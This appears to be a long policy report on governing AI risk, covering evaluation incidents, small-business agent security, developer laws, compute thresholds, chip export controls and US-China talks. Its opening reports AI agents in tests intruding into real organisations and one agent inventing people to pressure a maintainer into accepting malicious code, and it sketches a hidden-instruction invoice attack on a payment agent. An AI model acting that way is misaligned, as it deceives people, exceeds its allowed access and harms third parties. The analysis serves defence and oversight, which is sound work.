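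After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the intrusions to a misunderstanding with a testing partner: both companies thought the machines were offline, but they were connected to the internet. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, so it mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. It got in with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

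AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, which AISI had deliberately given internet access. Ten of the runs included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

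AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Faulty instructions in some runs also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut everything down within about an hour. Dedicated monitoring of the test as it ran could have caught the behaviour sooner.

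OpenAI's report recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. If three controls each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a firm that doesn't require a login has probably skipped monitoring too, so its real risk may be closer to one in ten.

Ordinary businesses don't usually ask a model to hack something, so these tests exaggerate how badly an office agent would behave. But a business that downloads a model runs it without the developer's filters, and few businesses have a security team that would notice strange traffic.

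Safeguards also hindered the incident response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the providers' filters blocked the material. Its staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.

### A small firm's agent

A furniture shop with eight employees might download an open-weight model and a free agent program, rent a server, and connect the agent to its email, files and payment account so that the agent can answer customers and pay suppliers. An invoice could then arrive with hidden instructions for the agent to pay a new account and forward the customer list.

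| The shop's decision | Safer choice | Who else could prevent the error | Would restraint by model developers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model to run | One trained to resist hidden instructions | Model developer | Somewhat |
| Who can reach the agent | Staff only, with a login | Software vendor, host | No |
| What it can read | One mailbox and one folder | Software vendor | No |
| What it can pay | Known suppliers, up to a daily limit | Software vendor, insurer | No |
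| What it can delete | Nothing without a delay and separate backups | Host | No |
| Who checks its work | A person approves each new payee | Software vendor, insurer | No |

The shop could have prevented all of these errors, but it knows the least about them. The vendor can prevent most of them for all its customers by shipping the program with safe settings. The insurer doesn't handle the system, but it can refuse to cover a firm that lets an agent pay strangers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, SecurityScorecard advises granting an agent only the access it needs and treating it like a user account that could do serious damage.

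Withholding the newest frontier model would hardly help the shop, since an older one can already read invoices and send payments. A developer could make the case in the first row safer by refusing to publish a model that follows hidden instructions too readily.

Restraint might do some harm here if newer models are more careful. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped by itself. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases. A newer model can also do more damage when it goes wrong, so the net effect of restraint is uncertain.

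### Will carelessness become normal?

Marr thinks competition is already making businesses careless. Many of the AI products he examined did not require a login by default, which he blames on the rush to adopt AI before rivals do. He considers the systems he scanned more exposed and misconfigured than any other software Intruder has investigated. Low cost also lets more people make these mistakes. Abdelwahab notes that many of Railway's newer customers arrive through an AI agent, and that their level of experience varies much more than that of the engineers the platform was built for.

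Firms also have too little incentive to prevent accidents that mostly harm others. Suppose a precaution costs a firm $500 a year and prevents an accident that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The accident would cost the firm $10,000 and its customers $90,000. The firm's own expected loss is only $100 a year, so it skips the precaution, even though the total expected loss is $1,000.

Liability is meant to close this gap by making the firm pay for its customers' losses. Varian's work on system reliability suggests that courts would also need to set a standard of care, such as a login on every agent and human approval of new payees. Insurance matters too, because a small firm may not have $90,000 to pay the victims and because an insurer has reason to check the firm's precautions before selling it a policy. Insurers in the nineteenth century similarly sent inspectors to look at the steam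 boilers they covered.

The boiler comparison has limits because a burst boiler is obvious and its owner is easy to identify. People can misuse an open AI server for months without the owner noticing, and SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of the hosts it found. Boilers also tend to burst one at a time, whereas 48% of those hosts used the same compressed model format. Insurers dislike losses that occur together, and one flaw in that format could produce thousands of claims in a week.

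Safe defaults have the best evidence so far. Railway changed a single rule and protected every customer from the mistake that hit PocketOS. The gap between Ollama and Open WebUI also supports them, although people use the two programs differently. If Ollama servers had been open as rarely as Open WebUI servers, Marr would have found about ten open servers instead of 1,652. Safe defaults can still fail when users change them, as the owners of 175,108 Ollama hosts did.

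Experience seems likely to reduce accidents that mainly hurt the firm itself, since PocketOS and Railway both had strong reasons to learn from theirs. Harm to strangers is harder to prevent, because the owner of a server that sends out someone else's spam may never learn of it, and legal duties on model developers would not govern that owner's choices. Software vendors and hosts are better placed to act, but they have to act quickly, because the number of exposed systems has grown by more than half in less than a year.

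## What laws on AI developers reach and what they miss

Unlike a safety framework, which binds only the company that writes it, a law can cover every developer of a certain kind, including those that would never adopt a framework voluntarily. The four sets of rules that matter most in December 2026 apply mainly to companies that train models or sell access to them, and contain much less about people who run a downloaded copy.

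| Rules | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model on the EU market; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Documentation and copyright policy; for systemic risk, also assessment, mitigation, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Office of the European Commission | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
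| California's SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; for larger companies, a published framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General and a new state office | January 2027 |
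| China's interim measures on generative AI | Service offered to the public in mainland China | Content rules; security assessment and registration for some services | Set by other laws; can include suspension | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | August 2023 |

### What the duties amount to

The EU AI Act places a few basic duties on most developers of general-purpose models. These include informing companies that build on the model and having a copyright policy, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If a model presents systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to write and follow a safety framework. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025,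 but the Act still applies to it. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. This is a strong power over a closed model, but a developer cannot recall published weights that others have already downloaded.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure from August 2026 to December 2027, and its rules for AI inside products such as toys and medical devices to August 2028, the National Law Review reports. The EU did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and punish on 2 August, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The delay therefore affects the part of the Act that would do most to restrain careless businesses. Even that part would probably not cover the furniture shop in the earlier example,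 because answering customers and paying suppliers are not high-risk uses.

California's SB 53 places more duties on AI developers with higher revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains a model above the act's compute threshold must publish a short report with each release and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Larger developers must also publish a framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from models they use internally. The act provides fines only for these larger developers, so smaller ones face none for ignoring their reporting duties.

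SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which excludes nearly all fraud. The theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A stolen model could circulate for months before that happened, and a warning would help most during that time. On the other hand, the law's exemption for public information requires a source other than an AI model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous advice by showing that a rival's model gives it too. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has no such requirement.

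New York's law copies most of California's, including both thresholds and the narrow definition of a reportable theft. The final text from the New York State Senate shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and makes large developers register, name their main owners and pay for the office that supervises them. Legislators reduced the penalties before the law took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

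Both states largely let companies decide what goes in their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said in Fortune (2026) that SB 53 means "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The group accused OpenAI of breaking that rule in February 2026. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity, which seemed to require extra safeguards under its framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. No independent body could settle the question before the model's release.

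A company can also write a less demanding plan for legal purposes. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework. Gallagher, writing from the Midas Project's point of view in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls it much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The difference mattered in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise to pause that was in the voluntary policy.

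The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be about $600 million.

One argument for letting companies write the rules is that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards, a point Gallagher cites from the policy writer Dean Ball. Gallagher prefers the model used in accounting, where an expert private body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. This would at least separate the people who write the rules from the companies that have to follow them.

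China regulates AI services more than the models behind them. Under the 2023 measures, a service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do little to restrain a military laboratory and perhaps little more to restrain a company that publishes model weights mainly for users abroad. Broader rules may follow. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

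### Federal action in the United States

Federal politicians have spent much of the past year deciding whether the state laws should remain in force. In December 2025 President Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The following March the White House asked Congress to override such laws but, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them.

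A bipartisan House draft in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, which Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) describes as potentially the country's first comprehensive one. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

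A single federal standard could be stricter than SB 53, especially if it included audits. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the main American restraints on developers would be company promises and occasional export orders like the one against Fable 5.

### Why laws count computing operations

A developer needs to know before training whether a law will apply. It can't be sure what the model will be able to do, but it knows roughly how much compute the run will take because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Outsiders can partly check that figure from the size of the cluster and the length of the run. When California's technology department reviews the thresholds in SB 53 each year, the law requires it to consider whether they are simple, whether developers can tell early if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify this.

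As methods improve, a given capability takes less compute to reach, so it eventually falls below a fixed compute threshold. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will drop below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. This is the earlier formula for falling costs, with compute in place of dollars. The table shows the same calculation for other rates within the range of published estimates.

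| Annual fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Twentyfold | 9 months | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |

Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce, and the computing needed falls sixfold each year. After three years, a developer could reproduce it with about $640,000 of computing, by renting many GPUs at $2 an hour that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A law that still covered that capability would have to cover many start-ups and university laboratories. The EU's lower threshold delays the problem by about 15 months compared with California's, and lowering a threshold tenfold again would add only another 15 months.

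Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that this figure includes post-training and that many of the models used considerably less. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were therefore not "frontier models" under the Californian definition.

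Anthropic may still be covered, since "most" doesn't rule out some larger models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer using the new methods could now match Fable 5 with about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the threshold in California's law.

Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that relying on 10²⁶ alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Even with a lower threshold, the intrusion might not have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety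 incident, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

California's first annual review is due by 1 January 2027, but the department can only make recommendations. It is instructed to keep the definition at the frontier, which could mean raising the threshold as leading developers use more compute. A higher threshold would suit a law meant for monitoring those developers, but models with a given capability would fall below it even sooner. Legislators anticipated this problem and warned in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

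### Other ways to draw the line

Tests for dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what lawmakers are concerned about. *MAIAM* recommends giving such tests the most weight when deciding who may use a powerful model, and treating compute only as a floor. But a developer can run the final tests only after training, and a faulty set-up can hide a model's ability, as the Japanese institute found with GLM-5.3. Companies also have a reason to prefer low scores. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He does not think Anthropic gave in, but independent testers would reduce the temptation.

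Another weakness of tests on open models is that they cover only the version the developer released. *MAIAM* cites researchers who removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for under $200. Regulators would have to test what a model can do after such changes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Revenue is easier to check than capability, and a revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up with hardly any sales can publish a model that thousands of criminals download, and a state laboratory may have no revenue at all.

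Spending thresholds have a similar problem to compute thresholds, and they may become outdated faster because chips also get cheaper. A developer might also receive subsidised computing or save money through distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address distillation by covering copies of frontier models that cost more than $5 million in computing to make. The final law dropped this provision, which would have missed cheaper copies but reached some developers who obtain a capability without paying for most of the training behind it.

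A law can combine several of these tests, so that a developer who falls outside one may still be covered by another. The EU already does this to some extent, since the Commission can classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, number of users and other evidence. This is more adaptable than a fixed threshold, but officials have to notice the model first, and they may not notice an open-weight model until its weights have been published.

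### Who the laws cover in practice

| Case | EU | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American developer | Yes | Yes, for models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Only for a public service in China |
| Foreign laboratory that publishes weights | Usually, unless it excludes the EU market | Only above 10²⁶ FLOP, with fines only for large companies | Public services, but perhaps not the weights alone |
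| Firm that modifies a downloaded model | Only after a very large modification | Probably not | If it offers a public service in China |
| Criminal group | No practical effect | No practical effect | No practical effect |

Large American developers are the easiest for these laws to reach because they have offices that officials can visit, income to pay fines and reputations to protect. The main gaps are that the laws don't cover smaller models below the threshold and let companies write their own frameworks.

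Laws that cover a foreign laboratory on paper may have little effect on it. Under EU guidance, according to PPC Land, a developer keeps its duties when another company builds its model into a European product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. A laboratory in Beijing could add that exclusion to its licence, or ignore the European Commission if it has no European assets to seize. In the United States, it might fall below both thresholds. DeepSeek's R1 used an estimated one twenty-fifth of the compute that would trigger the state laws. Newer Chinese models may have used more, but Anthropic's figures show that a very capable model can stay below the compute threshold.

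A firm that modifies a downloaded model usually does not have a developer's legal duties. EU guidance treats the firm as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Meta reported about 1.7 million GPU-hours for the largest Llama 2 model, so a third would be over 570,000. Removing that model's safety training cost $200, which would pay for 100 GPU-hours at $2 an hour. California's definition of a developer depends on how much compute the person has used, so it probably excludes such a firm as well. This exemption is sensible for a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but it also covers someone who removes the safeguards.

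Criminal groups already break laws with much harsher penalties than those in laws on AI developers, so a duty to publish a transparency report won't change what they do. Laws on developers affect these groups only by changing which models they can get.

### What partial coverage can achieve

A law can be useful without binding everyone, because it binds the developers most likely to reach a dangerous capability first, and their behaviour affects how soon others get it. If they protect their weights, nobody can get the capability early by stealing them. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, which few did when their commitments were voluntary, although they may redact details for security reasons. Officials could also learn of a danger from incident reports before an open model poses it, if the law defines incidents broadly enough.

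Laws can also apply to companies between the developer and the user. Most people can only run the largest open models by renting GPUs from a cloud company or using a copy that somebody else hosts. No host of GLM-5.3 blocked the attacks on Firefox, and governments could require hosts to look for attacks like these. They could also require cloud companies to check suspicious customers, order websites to remove dangerous files, or make sellers of AI agents ship them with safe settings. SB 53 and the RAISE Act include none of these measures.

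These measures would work best against people with little money or skill. A well-funded gang could buy its own GPUs or rent them in a country without such rules, and a smaller model might run on a single machine. The website order would have to come early, because people who already have a popular file can share it privately. Even an imperfect rule for hosts would raise the cost of running the largest open models, regardless of who trained them.

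Britain has mostly regulated AI where people use it, through existing regulators. This approach can reach a careless business whatever model it uses. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argues that this approach is not enough for the most advanced systems and proposes a flexible regulator to oversee their development. The paper also calls for defences against misuse of AI tools for biological design, so its proposal doesn't depend entirely on controlling the largest developers.

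### Attempts to stop development

Some campaigners want the law to stop frontier development instead of supervising it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A ban based on traits would not become outdated as a compute threshold does, but officials would need reliable tests for those traits. It would also have little effect on crimes that open models can already help people commit.

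On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings about the danger, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit does not name Moonshot or Z.ai, so a ruling against the five defendants would slow those two companies only by leaving them fewer new advances to copy.

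## Agreements between states and the control of chips

A government can use its laws to restrain a developer only where it can enforce them. To restrain a developer abroad, it needs either the other country's cooperation or control over something the developer has to buy.

Governments are difficult partners because they compete over AI while regulating it, and some use it for attacks. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in early September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Less than two weeks later, the two countries were discussing how to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading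 AI powers. Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsored the espionage campaign it found in 2025, and the FBI blames North Korea for the $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026.

### Why a state won't hold back alone

Barnett argues that a state that slows its AI development risks falling behind its rivals, so it will continue to hold back only if it is confident that they are slowing down too.

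Suppose two states agree to limit the size of training runs, and one of them considers cheating. It gains G if it finishes a forbidden model in secret and loses L if its rival catches it in time, which happens with probability q. Cheating is a bad bet when

qL > (1 − q)G

which means that q has to be greater than G / (G + L). If G and L are equal, inspectors need to catch just over half of all attempts. If a secret lead is worth ten times what the punishment would cost, they need to catch about 91%. The more decisive leaders expect advanced AI to be, the better the inspectors have to be. An honest state also has to prove that it isn't hiding anything, which could mean showing a rival its military data centres.

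Most plans for an agreement between states start with chips, because inspectors could track them more easily than most of what goes into a model. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building with a large power supply, and very few factories can make those chips. Data and software are easy to copy and hide, and researchers carry their methods in their heads.

### Following chips from the factory

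A small number of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so this concentration may last for some time. The concentration also makes new chips much easier to count than chips already sold.

| Step | What it tells or gives governments | How it can fail |
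|---|---|---|
| Count chips at the factory | How many exist | A new producer stays outside the agreement |
| License exports | A say in who buys them | Smuggling, or renting chips in another country |
| Track location | Whether chips are where their owners say | Tampering, or older chips without tracking |
| Monitor large data centres | Who is training large models | Small or secret clusters |
| Inspect one another | Whether rivals comply | A state refuses access |

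Location tracking could work by timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. Barnett wants governments to require a mechanism that disables a chip if its location can't be verified, and that owners can't switch off. He would also restrict direct purchases by small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large data centres, which would preserve their access while keeping the chips in a few places.

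Monitors would then have to tell forbidden training from permitted uses, such as answering customers' questions, ideally without seeing anyone's private data. The technology to do this is still at the prototype stage. If a state didn't trust it, the rivals could instead switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be convincing, but it would end the economic benefits of using existing models.

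The current distribution of chips favours an agreement between two countries. According to Epoch AI figures summarised by Mantell and Stewart, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. New capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total keeps growing at that rate, today's chips will make up roughly 40% of it in one year, 16% in two and 6% in three. A government that began tracking every new chip now would soon be tracking most of the world's computing power, even if it never found the old chips.

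Export controls may make an agreement on chips harder to reach in the long run. They keep advanced chips away from Chinese developers now, but they also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. An agreement would then have to cover factories that the United States and its allies don't control. Barnett prefers controls on chipmaking equipment, which would slow that industry's growth, but he doesn't expect any state to accept limits for long unless its rivals do too.

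### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could use American chips without importing them by renting time in data centres in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop this. Its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim is to prevent companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions.

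Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk future restrictions.

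"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, here is what a Chinese developer could do with 760:

| Task | Time or number |
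|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP | About 10 years |
| Train a model with DeepSeek-R1's estimated compute | About 5 months |
| Run Kimi K3 | About 42 copies at once |

The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to a frontier training run, a minor obstacle to matching an early 2025 model, and almost no obstacle to running an existing model. A developer might also rent less computing power from each of several unconnected data centres. The rule combines the totals of centres that share work over a network, so the developer would have to avoid networked centres or hide the connection.

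Chinese developers appear to expect the rule to have a real effect. Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Moonshot model is four months behind the best closed model at release, Moonshot's newest model would be seven months behind on average with six months between releases, and ten months behind with twelve. On these assumptions, the rule would give defenders about three more months, unless another open-weight developer released a comparable model sooner.

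People whom the newspaper doesn't identify made this forecast a week after the rule took effect, and it depends on a total loss of access. It's also hard to separate the rule's effect from that of measures against distillation. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

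Chip scarcity may also encourage developers to find more efficient methods. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. The company says a new design lets the model perform as well as models three or four times that size. If that is right and others copy the design, they will need fewer chips too.

The United States tightened its control of chips while loosening a control on model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export control category for some model weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the category, and the new rule formally abolishes it.

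### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers four reversible, six difficult to reverse, and five, including further algorithmic progress, almost impossible to reverse.

Untracked chips are a problem even before any agreement exists. Smugglers leave no sales records, and a government that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Powerful countries might be able to deal with a few small holdouts through diplomacy, economic pressure or threats of force. But a hidden cluster is dangerous if it is large enough for a prohibited training run, even if it holds only a small share of the world's chips.

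A hidden cluster also becomes more useful over time. In 100 days, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, far too few to reproduce a capability that takes 10²⁶ today. But if the compute required falls sixfold a year, a 100-day run on the same chips would be enough in just under two years, or in about three years if it falls threefold a year. So a missing shipment that inspectors judge too small to matter may become important within a few years.

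Developers could also spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract monitoring. This is difficult because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, but companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the traffic. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each response would affect more people who are doing nothing wrong, and a skilled developer might still disguise its traffic.

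Chip controls are weakest once a model exists, because training it may take 10,000 chips or more while running it takes only a few. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a cluster of 10,000 would use 14 megawatts, as much as roughly 12,000 American homes. The 18 chips that can run Kimi K3 would use as much as about 20 homes. Barnett suggests satellite images and studies of power infrastructure as less intrusive alternatives to inspection. These might reveal a large training site but would be little help in finding 18 chips in an office.

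If a catastrophically dangerous model became public, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, either by looking for forbidden work such as weapons design or by allowing chips to run only approved models. Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult.

His plan would do little about the harms that existing models make possible, because it would leave those models in use. Criminals could still run GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a careless business could still give its agent too much access. The plan matters most for capabilities that no open model has yet.

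Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model how capable it will be. He proposes fairly modest first steps, in which governments would locate existing chips, fund monitoring technology, require developers to report on dangerous capabilities, and exchange some information with rivals. But early action also creates political problems. Whoever runs a system that can disable chips found in unauthorised locations would have power over other countries' data centres, and many governments would hesitate to buy chips on those terms.

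### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that states will agree to halt AI development. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They point out that a voluntary halt would begin when a model showed dangerous abilities such as hacking, but armies want those abilities, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject a single American project to build superintelligence first, because China would notice it and act before it succeeded.

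Their alternative relies on fear of sabotage. If one state came close to building an AI that could dominate the others or escape its control, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this, no state would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could retaliate. In the formula for cheating, the threat of sabotage lowers the chance of gaining G.

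Sabotage could start with spying and then become more forceful:

1. Covert attacks that steal weights, spoil a training run or make chips fail more often.
2. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
3. Physical attacks on the same targets.
4. Threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that defending against all this is impractical. Building a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees might still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, build data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection for others to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

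The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas states might disagree for months about whether a training run was dangerous. A state that waited for certainty might act too late, but acting on suspicion might start a war over a harmless system. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay if the target has backup copies of its weights and other chips. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often fail on their own, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But hidden sabotage is a poor deterrent, since a government that mistakes it for a software bug won't learn that its rival is willing to attack.

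Supporters of deterring AI projects through threats of sabotage can argue that states may sabotage one another's projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and that clear rules would then make accidents less likely. This is a reasonable argument for the rules, but a less convincing one for relying on the threat, because a government might ignore a rival's project until it seemed decisive and then overreact.

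Deterrence also works only on those with something to lose. A state has data centres that others can attack, but a gang with a downloaded model doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add a second policy, which is to limit what terrorists and small hostile states can obtain by tracking advanced chips and stopping smugglers, protecting the weights of powerful models from theft, and building safeguards into AI services.

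The proposed policy would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. This makes sense for large clusters, since a terrorist group that can't get thousands of chips can't train a frontier model. But the group doesn't need to train one if somebody publishes the weights. Toner's objection that there are more people to watch as the cost falls also applies here. The policy protects best against a dangerous model that only a few closed developers have. It offers much less protection against hacking skills like those of K3.1 Pro, which are already public.

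### What the United States and China have agreed

After President Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the US and Chinese governments published short statements with almost the same content. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the White House uses President Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the same two points. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

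Most of what is known about what followed comes from officials' statements. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the incident channel would let each alert the other promptly, according to The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

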